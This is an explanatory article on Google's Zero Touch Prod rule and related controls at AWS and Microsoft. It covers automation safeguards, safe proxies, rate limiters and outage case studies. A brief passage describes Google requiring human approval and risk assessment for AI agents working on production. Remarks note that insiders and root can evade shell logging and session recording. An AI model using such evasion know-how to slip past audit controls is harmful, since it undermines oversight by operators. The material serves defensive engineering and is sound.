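# Zero Touch Prod and no-human-access operation at large cloud providers

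## What Zero Touch Prod requires and why Google adopted it

Zero Touch Prod (ZTP) is Google's rule that every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check before it takes effect, or go through an emergency route that leaves an audit record. Production ("prod") is the machines and software that serve real users, as opposed to the systems on which engineers develop and test. Amazon and Microsoft also restrict their staff's access to production, under other names and with somewhat different aims. Elsewhere the practice is less common. *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, a 2024 conference talk for security practitioners, calls it "a Google-ism" and describes engineers at otherwise well-defended companies who touch production every day.

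Most of the public evidence about ZTP comes from Google's own engineers, in talks, books and a security document.

### How engineers used to reach production

The rule mainly restricts site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep production services running. The *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on the job contrasts them with traditional system administrators, who ran services by hand and whose numbers had to grow with traffic. Google gave the work to software engineers, expecting them to get bored with repetitive tasks and automate them. But SREs still need a way to act when no program fits, and for years they did so by logging in.

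A later chapter of the same book recounts that engineers administered Google's early clusters by logging in to a well-known "master" machine. A file listed the role of each of the other machines, and a tool could send one command to many of them, so an engineer could reboot all the search machines at once. Engineers kept scripts for such jobs in their home directories. These accumulated until bringing new clusters into service depended on tens of thousands of lines of shell script owned by dozens of teams.

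They logged in over SSH (Secure Shell), a standard program that opens an encrypted command line on a remote machine. Anyone with a command line can do nearly everything the operating system allows. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues point out in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a second Google book (2020), that engineers mostly use this freedom for a few well-defined tasks, such as installing a package or restarting a program. It is hard to limit or audit what someone does in an open session, particularly if they want to evade the record or an intruder controls their laptop. Most of the old commands also needed root, the account with unlimited power over a machine, so people held root on many machines.

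Borg, the system that schedules and runs jobs across Google's machines, removed much of the need to log in to them. An engineer submits a job to Borg, specifying a program to run (perhaps as thousands of identical tasks) and the processors and memory it needs. Google says Borg then picks the machines, starts the tasks and restarts any that fail, possibly on another machine. Few engineers therefore need to know which machine their program is on. Borg runs hundreds of thousands of jobs, according to Google.

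Google still used SSH after it introduced Borg. In a document on how it protects its production services, Google (2024) gives three reasons: some debugging needs direct access to a machine, a shell is a good way to learn how the layers of the system fit together, and the higher-level tools may be down in a disaster.

Borg also allows powerful access through production roles, which are identities that can run jobs and own data. A person who belongs to a role can read, write or delete its data and run code with its authority. Google calls this access unilateral if the person can use it without anyone else's approval. The suite of controls that removes people from these roles is called No Persons, or NoPe.

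Google had begun cutting these privileges before it presented ZTP in public. Worried about sophisticated and persistent attackers, it replaced SSH for many administrative jobs with small services called Admin Servers. Each performs a fixed set of actions for callers on an access list and logs who asked for what. Someone with permission to install packages could no longer use that permission to read the logs of other programs on the same machine. Besides improving security, the change freed the cluster teams from their tangled scripts, and both benefits are also part of the case for ZTP.

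### The rule and its two aims

Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) set out the rule in *Zero Touch Prod*, a conference talk from Google's Borg SRE team in Zurich. They credited the rule to Seth Hettich, a former technical lead for production at Google. A change needs to satisfy only one of its three conditions.

Zero Touch Prod allows changes to production in three ways. In the first, automation makes the change without a person issuing it. For example, a release system installs a new version of a program after engineers have approved the code. In the second, a person may start the change, but software checks it first and can reject it. Google often does this with a safe proxy, a service that checks, logs and runs permitted commands on a person's behalf. The third is break-glass access, an emergency route around the normal controls, which Google audits.

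So the name overstates the rule. People still decide on changes and sometimes trigger them, but they can no longer reach production directly. This Time Self-Hosted's *Production Untouched by Human Hands*, a blog post by an engineer who worked on such projects at a large technology company, describes zero touch as "mostly an aspiration". The blogger also admits to using the label as marketing, to make managers value a worthwhile automation project more highly. Google's own wording varies in strength. Czapiński and Wolafka wrote that every change "must" take one of the three routes, while Google's 2024 document presents this as a goal for maintenance work and adds that individual services may need more time to adopt the latest controls.

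One aim of the rule is to prevent accidental outages. Google's SREs trace roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, a breakdown of thousands of incident reports from 2010 to 2017, gives new program versions as the trigger in 37% of cases and new configurations in 31%. None of these figures separates changes made by hand from those rolled out by a release system, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from manual changes. Czapiński and Wolafka estimate that ZTP could have prevented or mitigated a much smaller share, about 13% of the outages they counted as in scope.

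The other aim is to limit what a malicious employee, or an outsider with an employee's stolen credentials, can do. Barrett and colleagues ask readers to imagine the worst damage they could do to their organization on purpose, and then the worst mistake they could make with good intentions. The answers overlap a great deal because a server receives the same command whether the sender is careless or hostile, so one set of controls can serve both aims.

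### Three ways to cause an outage

Czapiński and Wolafka opened with three imagined outages. In the first, an SRE wants to shut down a service for maintenance in a "drained" cluster, one that no longer receives user traffic. The engineer mistypes the cluster's name, pastes the wrong command or types into the wrong terminal window, and takes down a cluster that is serving users. Software can catch this kind of error fairly easily. One safety check they propose refuses to stop a service that still has user traffic configured for it.

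In the second outage, an SRE, or someone who has taken over an SRE's account, deliberately brings a service down. Anyone who knows how to run a service also knows how to break it. A check for honest mistakes protects less well here, because an attacker can look for a harmful command that passes. Czapiński and Wolafka's answer is to require a second person to approve dangerous commands, which they compare to the peer review Google already required for code changes.

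In the third, an SRE wants to reboot some servers and delete old data, and writes a quick script that connects to each machine over SSH. Nobody reviews it. A mistake with a wildcard or a variable makes the script match every machine and data it was not meant to delete, and the mistake takes effect at once because nothing limits the script's speed. The script is a form of automation, so the first branch of Hettich's rule must require more than the use of a program. Czapiński and Wolafka want automation that has only the permissions its task requires, uses a safety check and limits the rate at which it changes production.

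### The Amazon S3 outage of 2017

Amazon had already had a real incident close to the first of these. S3, the Simple Storage Service, holds files for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the S3 team was investigating a slow billing system in the Northern Virginia region on the morning of February 28, 2017. At 9:37 Pacific time, an authorized team member following an established playbook ran a command to remove a small number of servers from a subsystem that billing used. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed more servers than intended.

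Some of those servers supported the index, which holds the location of every stored object in the region. Others supported the placement subsystem, which allocates space for new objects. Both subsystems lost so much capacity that AWS had to restart them fully. It had not done this in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than it expected. Customers could begin to retrieve files again by 12:26 p.m., and S3 was working normally at 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command. King (2017), in *Here’s Why Amazon’s Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, named Slack and Trello among the affected products. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its status page because the page's administration console depended on S3.

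The engineer had permission and was following a written procedure, so a rule that only kept unauthorized people out would not have helped. AWS blamed the tool, which "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". It made the tool remove capacity more slowly and added a safeguard to stop removals that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. In ZTP's terms, AWS kept the person in the process but put a software check between the person and the change.

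### The arithmetic of many engineers

A single outage gives no idea of how often to expect the next one. Czapiński and Wolafka approached that question with a calculation. They put a healthy on-call team at 14 people. Two engineers on call at a time, each for a third of the time, makes six; a spare makes seven; and the team covers two sites. Suppose that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance that one engineer does not is 0.999, and the chance that none of the 14 does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 14 times. The chance of at least one major outage is therefore

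1 − 0.999^14 ≈ 0.014, or about 1.4%.

A company with 100 services and a separate team for each has 1,400 SREs, and the same formula gives

1 − 0.999^1,400 ≈ 0.75, or about 75%.

The multiplication assumes that engineers err independently. Real mistakes often share a cause, such as a confusing tool or a bad playbook, which bunches outages together and lowers the chance of having at least one. At the extreme, if all 1,400 engineers either erred together or not at all, the chance would stay at 0.1%. The formula also assigns everyone the same risk, although a new hire on call during an incident surely runs a higher risk than a colleague who is writing code. Unequal risks barely change the result, however, if they are small and have the same average.

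A bigger weakness is that the 0.1% is an assumption made for the example, with no time period attached, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.01%, the figure for 1,400 engineers drops to 13%, and at 1% an outage is close to certain. Also, if each team can touch only its own service, the risk to each service stays at 1.4%, and the 75% is the chance of an outage somewhere in the company.

The calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of Google's outage rate. It shows why a large company would worry about a risk that a single team can reasonably ignore. It also suggests reducing the number of people with dangerous access, as well as each person's error rate. Czapiński and Wolafka doubted that training alone would be enough. They conceded that automation makes mistakes too, but said engineers have to fix it only once, "whereas humans join and leave a team all the time".

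### An order of preference

The rule permits three routes, so engineers must choose among them. In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) described how their group, Google's SREs for privacy and security services, makes that choice, and cautioned that other teams may work differently. They listed four methods, each giving a person slightly more access than the one before. An engineer must use the first one on the list that can do the job.

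1. Automation comes first and handles the vast majority of changes. When new machines arrive, for example, several network services need to know their addresses. The team built a pipeline that finds the machines and updates those services. It delays the machines' first jobs by several days, a price the team accepted for consistency.
2. Next is a guided tool, which a person operates but which keeps that person "on the rails". One of the team's release tests requires someone to press a physical button, much like the one on a security key. The tool makes the test easy to trigger, and the tester presses the button and approves the release.
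3. If no tool can make the change, the engineer sends a colleague the exact command and a justification. Approval allows that command to run once. Engineers mostly need this during incidents, for instance to steer traffic away from a failing region that automation missed.
4. Emergency access is the last resort, for an incident that cannot wait when both the tools and the approval system have failed the engineer.

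The middle option in Hettich's rule is split into two methods here. A guided tool limits a person to actions its designers foresaw, while a peer-approved command can be nearly anything, and its safety depends largely on the approving colleague's judgment.

The choice of step depends on engineering time as well as risk. For planned work, Beekley and Bird expect an engineer to build the missing tool before making the change. But their team left the rotation of a few unusual credentials at the third step, because automating it would have saved perhaps a couple of hours a year. Bird said the lower steps will not disappear because engineering time is finite and nobody can predict everything engineers will need to do during an incident.

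Google now applies similar caution to AI agents that work on production, since they can improvise. Google's *AI in SRE*, from May 2026, rules out standing access for these agents and requires a risk assessment of every action they propose. Taking a group of servers out of service, for example, might be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk during a regional peak. People approve the agents' actions at first, and Google grants more autonomy in stages.

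### Three different promises

Beekley told the audience that nobody on the team has "ambient unilateral access to production", meaning that nobody holds a privilege they can use alone, at any moment, through the ordinary routes. People can still change production by hand, and the bottom half of the team's list consists of ways to do so. Cloud providers make several similar promises, and a customer who hears one may assume another.

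None of the three companies promises that humans never change production. Google's Zero Touch Prod (ZTP) comes closest, but it still lets people start changes that software has checked and use break-glass access in an emergency.

Another is that no human has standing access, meaning privileges that stay in place whether or not anyone needs them. Microsoft promises this for Microsoft 365, its suite of online office services, and calls it zero standing access. By default, its staff have no privileged access to the service or to customer data. They can request it for a specific task and a limited time, so people still work in production once approved. Service team accounts also keep limited read access to system metadata for troubleshooting, so some standing access remains.

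The promise that no human can read customer data is different again, because it still allows people to change production. AWS makes this promise for the Nitro System, the foundation of its rented servers, which it built with no mechanism for anyone to log in to the host machine or read the memory of a customer's server. AWS staff still maintain these machines through a restricted set of logged commands. The promise doesn't cover everything AWS sells. AWS lists its key management service and several others as having "zero operator access", meaning that staff have no technical means to reach customer data. For other systems that hold such data, it relies on minimal privileges, monitoring and the approval of sensitive operations by more than one person.

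A guarantee that staff cannot see customer data would not have prevented the S3 outage, because the engineer's command removed servers and did not need to read anyone's files. A ban on standing access might not have prevented it either, since an authorized engineer fixing a billing fault had a good reason to request access.

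## How automation changes production without an operator

When automation changes production, people decide what to change beforehand, by writing and approving code. Software then has to apply the change to thousands of machines and stop if something goes wrong.

### From code review to the fleet

Google Cloud's customer documentation describes how Google reviews and tests code changes. An engineer writes the code and its tests, then asks a colleague to review it. Each directory of Google's shared code repository has designated reviewers, and one of them must approve any change there. The author can then make minor edits, but a substantial one cancels the approval. The tests run again when the author submits the code, and a failure blocks the submission. For a major change, senior engineers must also approve a design document before the work begins.

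A second round of tests covers everything that recent changes could have affected. Some of these tests are too slow to run during review, and the largest use entire physical sites. The tests also check that engineers can safely roll back to the previous version. When a test fails, the system can often identify the change responsible and undo it.

Even after source code is reviewed, a person could substitute a different program when the code is built to run on Borg. Czapiński and Wolafka pointed out that without a further check, SREs can run any program with any settings. Google's check is Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which admits a change only if it carries a tamper-evident signature, comes from an identified build system and source location, and has been approved by someone other than its author. The build must also be verifiable, meaning that Google can trace the finished program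 back to its source. Czapiński and Wolafka wanted the same peer review for a job's settings, because the wrong settings can make a harmless program do damage.

BAB establishes where a program came from but doesn't check whether it works. It also doesn't stop an engineer from shutting down a job or going back to an older version that passed review but has a known security hole. It depends on someone having time to review each version, which is harder to arrange for experimental code.

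The rollout tests whether the program works. Google Cloud's rollout tool divides the copies of a service into waves. The first waves are small and update one location at a time, while later waves are larger and update several locations in parallel. Some copies, called canaries, run the new version while the rest stay on the old one as a control group. An automated service compares the health of the two groups and returns a pass or a fail. The tool also waits between steps, a pause known as bake time, so that slow faults such as memory leaks have time to appear.

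If a rollout step fails, the automation alerts the service's owners and pauses or reverses the step. A wave that has started may run into the night or the weekend, but a new one must wait for the team's business hours. A typical rollout takes a week. Google tells engineers handling an incident to roll back any recent release they can't rule out as the cause, even if its rollout has finished.

### Limits on the automation itself

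A system that can update every service can also break every service. Czapiński and Wolafka proposed three safeguards against this.

Under authority delegation, automation receives only the permissions its task requires. A tool that manages jobs for the Maps team, for instance, does not need access to Gmail's databases. If the tool has a bug or someone steals its credentials, the damage stays within Maps.

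Permissions don't help when several systems take actions that are reasonable individually but harmful in combination. One system may be rebooting machines for a kernel update while another takes machines away for repair. Czapiński and Wolafka therefore want critical systems to consult an independent safety check before they act. Because the check receives requests from all of them, it can refuse a reboot that would leave too few machines running. It can also freeze all production changes during an outage.

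Perot and Schulman (2018) presented a Google service of this kind, called SRSly. It determines which constraints apply to a request and approves the request only if all of them pass. Engineers can override a constraint, for example to install an urgent security patch faster than usual, but the override expires automatically. Perot and Schulman were also concerned that a mistake in SRSly's configuration could affect every system that relies on it. They recommended testing the configuration, rolling changes out slowly, splitting the service into separate parts and having a "Big Red Button".

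The remaining safeguard is rate limiting, which caps how quickly automation can install software, reboot servers or push new settings. A bad change still does harm, but it reaches only some of production before monitoring or a person can stop it. After the S3 outage of 2017, AWS similarly changed its own tool to remove server capacity more slowly.

### Four ways to push a configuration file

Barrett and colleagues apply these ideas to the common task of sending a new configuration file to a group of web servers. Engineers keep the file in version control and review each edit. Automation then sends it to a few servers, checks their health and continues through the rest. Barrett and colleagues compare four ways for the automation to write to the servers. These differ mainly in how much else they allow.

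To send a web server a new configuration file, the automation can log in over SSH as the account that runs the server. It can also package the file as a software update and use the system that already installs new versions of the server. A third option is SSH with a forced command, a setting that makes a key run a single script regardless of what the caller requests. The script accepts the file, checks it and restarts the server. Engineers can also write a custom receiver, a small program beside or inside the web server that accepts only configuration files. Google's method is close to a receiver inside the server.

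| Method | What a stolen credential allows | What a bug can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH with a full command line | Stop the server, replace its program, read its data | Take down all the servers together | Poor audit record |
| Software update | Anything from one file to any program, depending on what the system accepts | Equally varied, though existing health checks and gradual rollout can contain it | Can be too slow or disruptive for settings that change often |
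| SSH with a forced command | Send a configuration file, including a harmful one | Send a bad file that passes the script's check | Hard to extend to many different actions |
| Custom receiver | Send a configuration file, including a harmful one | Send a bad file that passes the receiver's check | More code to write and maintain |

The full command line is popular all the same, because it usually exists already and requires little new code.

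Even the narrow methods leave a gap, because a configuration file can itself be harmful. Barrett and colleagues suggest having a separate system sign the file, with the web server rejecting anything unsigned. Someone who takes over the delivery automation can then deliver only files that the signing system has approved. (Unless the signature also covers a version or a date, an old approved file would still get through.)

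They also suggest a central rate limiter built separately from the rollout automation. Before updating a server, the automation must obtain a token from the limiter, valid only for that server. Suppose a bug makes the automation treat all 1,000 servers as its first group of ten. It requests 1,000 tokens, the limiter issues ten, and the other 990 servers reject the file. A limit inside the rollout program might have failed with the rest of the program. The separate limiter is also small enough to test very carefully, and engineers can reuse it for reboots and program releases.

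### Describing the result instead of the steps

The web server example automates a list of steps: send the file to one place, check, then send it to the next. Google calls such a list a workflow, and by 2014 it had too many. *Prodspec and Annealing* (Palatin and Beyer, 2021) reports that teams commonly ran tens of services each. Writing a workflow took so much effort that teams had them only for frequent tasks, such as installing a new version. They often did rarer jobs by hand, and any scripts for those jobs were frequently out of date.

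Workflows also interfered with each other. Before restarting a cache, an engineer had to consider whether another workflow was restarting the other caches. The number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950.

Google's replacement starts from the desired result. Prodspec holds a description of what production should look like, for example which version of a program should run in which clusters. Engineers edit fairly simple configuration files, and software expands them into a detailed description, validates it and saves it as a snapshot that nobody can alter. Annealing then makes production match. For each item in the description, such as one job or one database schema, it repeats a loop:

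1. Select the snapshot to use, normally the latest.
2. Compare it with production, and stop if they match.
3. Run the safety checks, and stop if any of them fails.
4. Make the change.

A failed check only delays a change, because the loop soon runs again. One check blocks changes on weekends and holidays, and another blocks them while an alert is firing. A third blocks changes that would reduce a service's capacity below its recent peak use.

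The first check Google built makes sure changes happen in the right order. Suppose engineers want to run fewer copies of a service in one cluster. The load balancer, which distributes requests among clusters, must send less traffic there before the service loses any copies, or the remaining ones will be overloaded. The engineers change the intended traffic and the intended number of copies at the same time. Before Annealing removes any copies, the check compares the load balancer with its description and delays the removal until they match.

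A separate component handles larger rollouts. It selects the items that are ready, updates them, evaluates the result and repeats until it finishes or finds a problem. In 2021 the whole system was making hundreds of changes per second. Google manages most of its production this way, according to its abstract for an @Scale conference talk, though Palatin and Beyer say the approach suits data pipelines and batch jobs poorly.

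Palatin explained two of the design choices in Google's podcast interview *Automation with Pierre Palatin*. One is to specify totals instead of differences. If an instruction to add 10 copies of a program seems to fail and the system retries it, production may end up with 20 extra copies, whereas repeating an instruction to have 50 copies still gives 50. The other is to apply changes continuously. When people push changes only occasionally, the configuration gradually stops matching production, and an engineer pushing one edit may also release two weeks of other people's edits. Palatin said this had caused many outages at Google.

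A system that makes production match a description will also apply any errors in that description. If an error cuts a configuration file in half, the missing half might have listed a database, which the system could then delete. Google therefore generally doesn't treat a missing entry as an instruction to delete. Engineers must explicitly mark anything they want removed.

Google still requires a person to approve a few especially critical changes, such as deleting data. Palatin and Beyer avoid manual approval elsewhere because they have found that it rarely adds anything and that people who approve too many requests stop paying attention. Palatin conceded in the interview that automated health checks sometimes miss a spike on a graph that any engineer would notice, but he thought people miss more overall. Neither source gives figures for this.

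The pipeline that Beekley and Bird's team built to connect new machines to the network reflects the same preference, although people still buy the hardware. Beekley and Bird stressed that automation itself needs validation, and they recommended testing release pipelines from the outside and monitoring their internals.

### How often Meta releases without a person

Meta has published unusually detailed figures on automated releases, although it is not a large cloud provider. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes three weeks of data from the company's deployment tool, which managed more than 30,000 release pipelines. Among pipelines for ordinary services, 97% released new versions without manual validation. About 55% released whenever a code change passed its tests, and the other 42% released on a schedule, usually daily or weekly. In early 2018, only 12% of services had fully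 automated deployment, and engineers deployed 47% without any automation tool.

Conveyor relies on catching bad releases early. For ordinary services, 5.4% of deployments failed, mostly in the first phases, when few users could notice. Developers later reverted or patched 0.92% of the deployments that finished. Grubic and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit on the faults their health checks missed, because developers sometimes revert a release for other reasons.

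The largest services depend more on people. Only 71.8% of their pipelines were fully automated, and developers reverted or patched 3.14% of finished deployments. Their health checks also raised many false alarms. In 41.3% of deployments, a check reported a problem and a person continued anyway. One of these services was an AI training job, whose software Meta avoids updating during a run.

Failures tended to come very early or very late in a deployment. A crash shows up on the first few machines, but a subtle loss of performance may appear only when the new version runs almost everywhere. Grubic and colleagues therefore recommend fully updating one region in the middle of a rollout instead of waiting until the end to fully update any region.

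These figures show that a large company can release most of its software without a person approving each step. The study gives no failure rate for the manual deployments of 2018, so the figures can't be used to judge whether this made releases safer.

### How automation fails

The 2016 Google book describes an early case in which automation wiped an entire Bigtable cluster at once. Engineers had set up the large database so that it didn't use the first of the 12 disks in each machine. A year later, an automated process treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine stored nothing and was safe to erase. Google lost no data permanently because it had other live copies. It learned to be careful about letting automation rely on implicit signs that an action is safe.

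Google Cloud had a much more visible failure on June 12, 2025. Google had recently added code to Service Control, the system that checks whether requests to its services are within their quotas. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the code had gone through the normal region-by-region rollout, but the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change. No such change took place during the rollout, so the canaries never ran the faulty code and stayed healthy.

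At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields in each region, crashed, restarted and crashed again. The code lacked proper error handling and had no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new behavior for a few projects at a time. According to a copy of the report on the status page of Ventrata, a Google customer, a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, before it reached customers.

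thenote.app's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces Google's first account, which blamed an invalid automated quota update and put the outage at three hours. Google recovered by bypassing the quota check, and most regions were back within two hours. The us-central1 region took longer because its database became overloaded. BestHub, summarizing Google's report, attributes the overload to copies of Service Control that all restarted together. They should have waited for random and increasing intervals between attempts. Customers' running servers mostly kept working, according to BTW Media, but customers had trouble using Google's interfaces to inspect, enlarge or repair them.

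Google Cloud says it rolls out both programs and configurations gradually. In this case, the program went out gradually but the policy data went everywhere at once, even though either could crash the service.

Amazon's failure four months later began inside an automated system and involved no bad input. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS products depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names into network addresses, and AWS automation keeps its DNS records up to date. Resiliency Architect's *AWS N. Virginia Region Service Disruption* (2025) describes a planner that monitors health and draws up plans for the records, and an enactor that applies those plans. A hidden race condition, a bug that appears only when events happen in a particular order, left the record for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia with no addresses. Mishra's *Technical Autopsy of the AWS US-EAST-1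 Internal DNS Resolution Failure* explains that DNS servers then returned a valid but empty answer, so programs could not find the database.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the disruption lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 to 2:20 p.m. the next day, or 14 hours and 32 minutes. DynamoDB itself had elevated errors for less than three hours. The rest came from other systems that the first failure had disrupted. Customers could not start new servers from 2:25 a.m. to 10:36 a.m., and some load balancers had connection errors from 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m., according to meetpateltech's summary, *AWS Service Disruption in US-EAST-1 Region*. AWS limited how fast customers could launch servers and then gradually relaxed the limit. Converge Digest counted more than 75 affected AWS services, some of which were still working through backlogs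 that afternoon.

The major incidents on record for 2026 don't include a comparable case. AWS publishes a summary after its broadest failures, and as of July 2026 the newest was for October 2025. On October 20, 2026, an external power disruption unrelated to automation caused an outage of about six hours in part of Google's London region, Google Cloud reported. Smaller automation failures may well have happened without a public report.

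### Do engineers fix automation only once?

Czapiński and Wolafka claim that engineers have to fix automation only once. The idea goes back at least to 2016, when Google wrote that a bug fixed in the code stays fixed "once and forever". This seems right for a known bug. After the S3 outage, AWS could build a minimum capacity limit into one tool, which was surely more reliable than warning every future operator.

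But the argument covers one bug at a time, and new bugs keep appearing. The same chapter of Google's book describes automation for setting up clusters that got worse even though nobody had broken it. Google had given a dedicated team the job of running it, so the engineers who understood each service no longer had much reason to keep its automation current. Meanwhile, the systems it had to configure were changing more than a thousand times a day. The process became slow and inaccurate again until Google made the service teams responsible for it. The Bigtable process also failed because its assumptions did not match the machines around it.

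The argument also leaves out how much damage a bug does before anyone fixes it. The talk's own assumed numbers give a rough idea of the trade. If 1,400 engineers in 100 teams each have a 0.1% chance of taking down their own service, the company loses on average

1,400 × 0.001 = 1.4 services.

Now suppose one automated system replaces them and takes down all 100 services when it fails. It does the same damage on average if its chance of failing over the same period is 1.4 ÷ 100, or 1.4%. If a gradual rollout stops each failure after five services, that break-even chance rises to 1.4 ÷ 5, or 28%. Without a gradual rollout, the true break-even chance is below 1.4%, because losing 100 services together is worse than losing them one by one, when the others can help with the recovery.

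The case for automation depends more on containing bugs than on fixing them permanently. Meta's 5.4% failure rate is tolerable because most failures stop early. Google's outage in June 2025 was global because the bad data skipped the gradual rollout. Amazon's DNS failure began in a single region but spread through the services that depended on DynamoDB there.

Automation can also make recovery harder. Google's 2016 chapter repeats a warning from aviation and industry that as automation takes over daily work, operators lose practice and their understanding of the system goes out of date. When the automation fails, they may be unable to run the system by hand, or the manual controls may no longer exist. Google uses regular drills to counter the loss of practice.

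## How safe proxies run commands for people

Engineers still have to do the work that automation doesn't cover. According to Google's 2020 account of its safe proxies, engineers there do most administrative work with command-line tools. Some of these tools can turn off a server, and an engineer who specifies the wrong targets can stop several of the programs that answer users' requests.

Google built the Tool Proxy, a program that receives a command over the network and runs it on the engineer's behalf, so the tools don't have to change. Google could have added logging and approval to every tool instead, but keeping track of them all would have been difficult and expensive.

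### A command's path through the Tool Proxy

Suppose an engineer wants to stop a job on Borg. The usual command begins with `borg kill`. The engineer now types `tool-proxy-cli --proxy_address admin-proxy` in front of it, which sends the command to a proxy with the name admin-proxy. The proxy then takes these steps:

1. It logs the request, and it also logs each check that follows.
2. It consults its policy and confirms that the engineer belongs to a group that may use the tool.
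3. If the policy demands multi-party authorization (MPA), meaning approval by a second authorized person, it waits for that approval.
4. It runs the command and waits for the result.
5. It returns the output, any error messages and a code that indicates whether the command succeeded.

The engineer uses the tool as before, apart from the prefix and the wait. Google recommends that safe proxies offer the same interface as the system behind them.

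### What the policy permits

Google published a short sample policy for the Tool Proxy. Its settings mean the following:

| Setting | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `proxy_role = 'admin-proxy'` | The proxy's identity is admin-proxy |
| `borg`, under `tools` | These rules cover the borg command-line tool |
| `mpm = 'client@live'` | Take the tool from the current version of the "client" software package |
| `binary_in_mpm = 'borg'` | Run the program "borg" from that package |
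| `any_command = true` | Accept any parameters |
| `allow = ['group:admin']` | Only members of the admin group may make requests |
| `require_mpa_approval_from = ['group:admin-leads']` | Someone from the admin-leads group must approve |
| `unit_tests` | Try the policy on the command `file.borgcfg up` and expect it to allow the command |

The two package settings make the proxy run its own copy of the tool, so an engineer, or an intruder on the engineer's laptop, can't substitute an altered one.

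The sample policy accepts any parameters, so the proxy treats a harmless borg command the same as a destructive one. An engineer would need a lead's approval even to list jobs, and the proxy would not help the lead notice a mistyped cluster name. Other policies can separate safe commands from risky ones. In its 2024 document on production services, Google describes proxies that run safe commands immediately, such as listing how much of a resource a service uses, and require approval for risky ones, such as deleting files. This saves engineers a lot of waiting, and someone with a stolen account can run only the safe commands without another person's approval.

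The sample's one test is also weak because it checks only that the policy allows a command it should allow. A policy that mistakenly gave the whole company access would pass. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing that people have enough access for their jobs and no more, which requires also testing that the policy refuses commands it should refuse.

### Why servers must refuse direct connections

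An engineer could skip the proxy by leaving off the prefix and running the command directly, so Google modified its servers to accept administrative actions only from admin-proxy, except in break-glass situations. Without that change, the proxy would still catch mistakes by people who remembered to use it, but an attacker could go around it.

The same arrangement works without a command-line tool. Programs at Google usually communicate through remote procedure calls (RPCs), requests that one program sends another over the network. A proxy can sit between the two programs, check each call and pass it on. The target's configuration lists which calls each type of client may make, and the target rejects any that don't come through the proxy. A company can add controls this way to commercial software whose code it can't modify, as long as it can block other routes to the software.

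Czapiński and Wolafka also propose putting such proxies in front of user data, where they can limit which records an engineer may query and how quickly. A low enough rate limit prevents bulk copying of the data. But a proxy also gives power to the engineers who maintain it. Czapiński and Wolafka's final design therefore adds a second proxy, so that neither the service's SREs nor the proxy's own SREs have unilateral access.

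### From fixed operations to arbitrary commands

The Tool Proxy suits jobs that an existing tool can do. For other work, Google has two designs, one that gives engineers less freedom than the Tool Proxy and one that gives them more.

The more restrictive design is a narrow API (application programming interface), a service that offers only a few fixed operations. Google introduced these for teams that had been using SSH to run a handful of commands from a playbook or to fetch data in a predictable format. It prefers them to proxies because they are the safest and easiest to audit. But someone must know in advance which operations people will need and write code for each one.

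For teams that can't predict which commands they will need, Google built a replacement for SSH that can run arbitrary commands. A small program on each machine executes any command it receives from a proxy run by a security team, and accepts commands from nowhere else. The proxy can decide whether to allow a command based on its arguments, the settings in which it will run, how often people have been running it, the stated reason and whether a second person has approved it. This allows precise rules for commands in a team's playbook. When something fails in a way the playbook doesn't cover, an engineer can still run the necessary debugging commands if a colleague approves them. Only a few teams that work on low-level infrastructure still use a shell, the open command line that SSH provides.

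Freedom for the engineer makes the record harder to interpret:

| Design | What an engineer can request | What the log can show | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow API | A few fixed operations | The operation and its inputs | Very little |
| Tool Proxy | Whatever the policy allows an existing tool to do | The full command and who approved it | What the tool did with an unusual combination of options |
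| SSH proxy | Almost any command, with approval | The full command and who approved it | What a script did after the command started it |
| Open shell | Anything the account can do | That a session took place, perhaps with a transcript | Much of what happened |

Barrett and colleagues want each log entry to record a specific action, such as someone sending out a configuration file with a particular cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. An investigator can use the hash to find the exact file in version control, but an entry showing that an engineer ran `fix.sh` is of little use unless somebody kept a copy of the script. The approver has the same difficulty before the command runs. Barrett and colleagues point out that approvers can be much more confident about what they are authorizing when the request is for a small, well-defined operation.

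With an open shell, the log may show only that an engineer connected. Many companies also record the commands, but Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade common methods, such as saving the shell's command history. The Linux vendor Red Hat cautions in *Getting started with Session Recording on RHEL* that its recordings of the root user are unreliable because root can get around the recorder. Even a complete transcript may be hard to follow, because a reviewer has to replay programs that redraw the whole screen, and one SSH connection can carry several sessions at once. AWS cannot log the contents of SSH sessions that customers run through its Session Manager service, because the service only carries data that SSH has already encrypted.

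Google tried to make SSH safer with a central system that controlled who could connect, logged commands and sent them to software that looked for malicious behavior. But the software could detect a malicious command only after it had run, and an attacker could disguise what the command did. Google later removed shell access to production from most of its staff.

### A smaller company's version

Reddit began building a similar system with far fewer engineers. *Systematising Production Operations* (Dodd, 2025) presented Control Tower, which turns long manual procedures into single commands. Reddit's engineers still have to restart programs, restore backups and move traffic by hand. They were often unsure how to do these tasks or whether they had access, and service owners worried that someone would make a mistake.

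To move traffic away from a cluster at Reddit, an engineer types `rct traffic drain` with the cluster's name and a ticket number as justification. The request goes to an admission server, which confirms the engineer's identity and checks it against a list of permitted groups. The server then calls a "control tower", a small service that contains the code for the operation. The team responsible for that part of production writes and owns the control tower. Reddit's SREs own the admission server and take advice from the security team.

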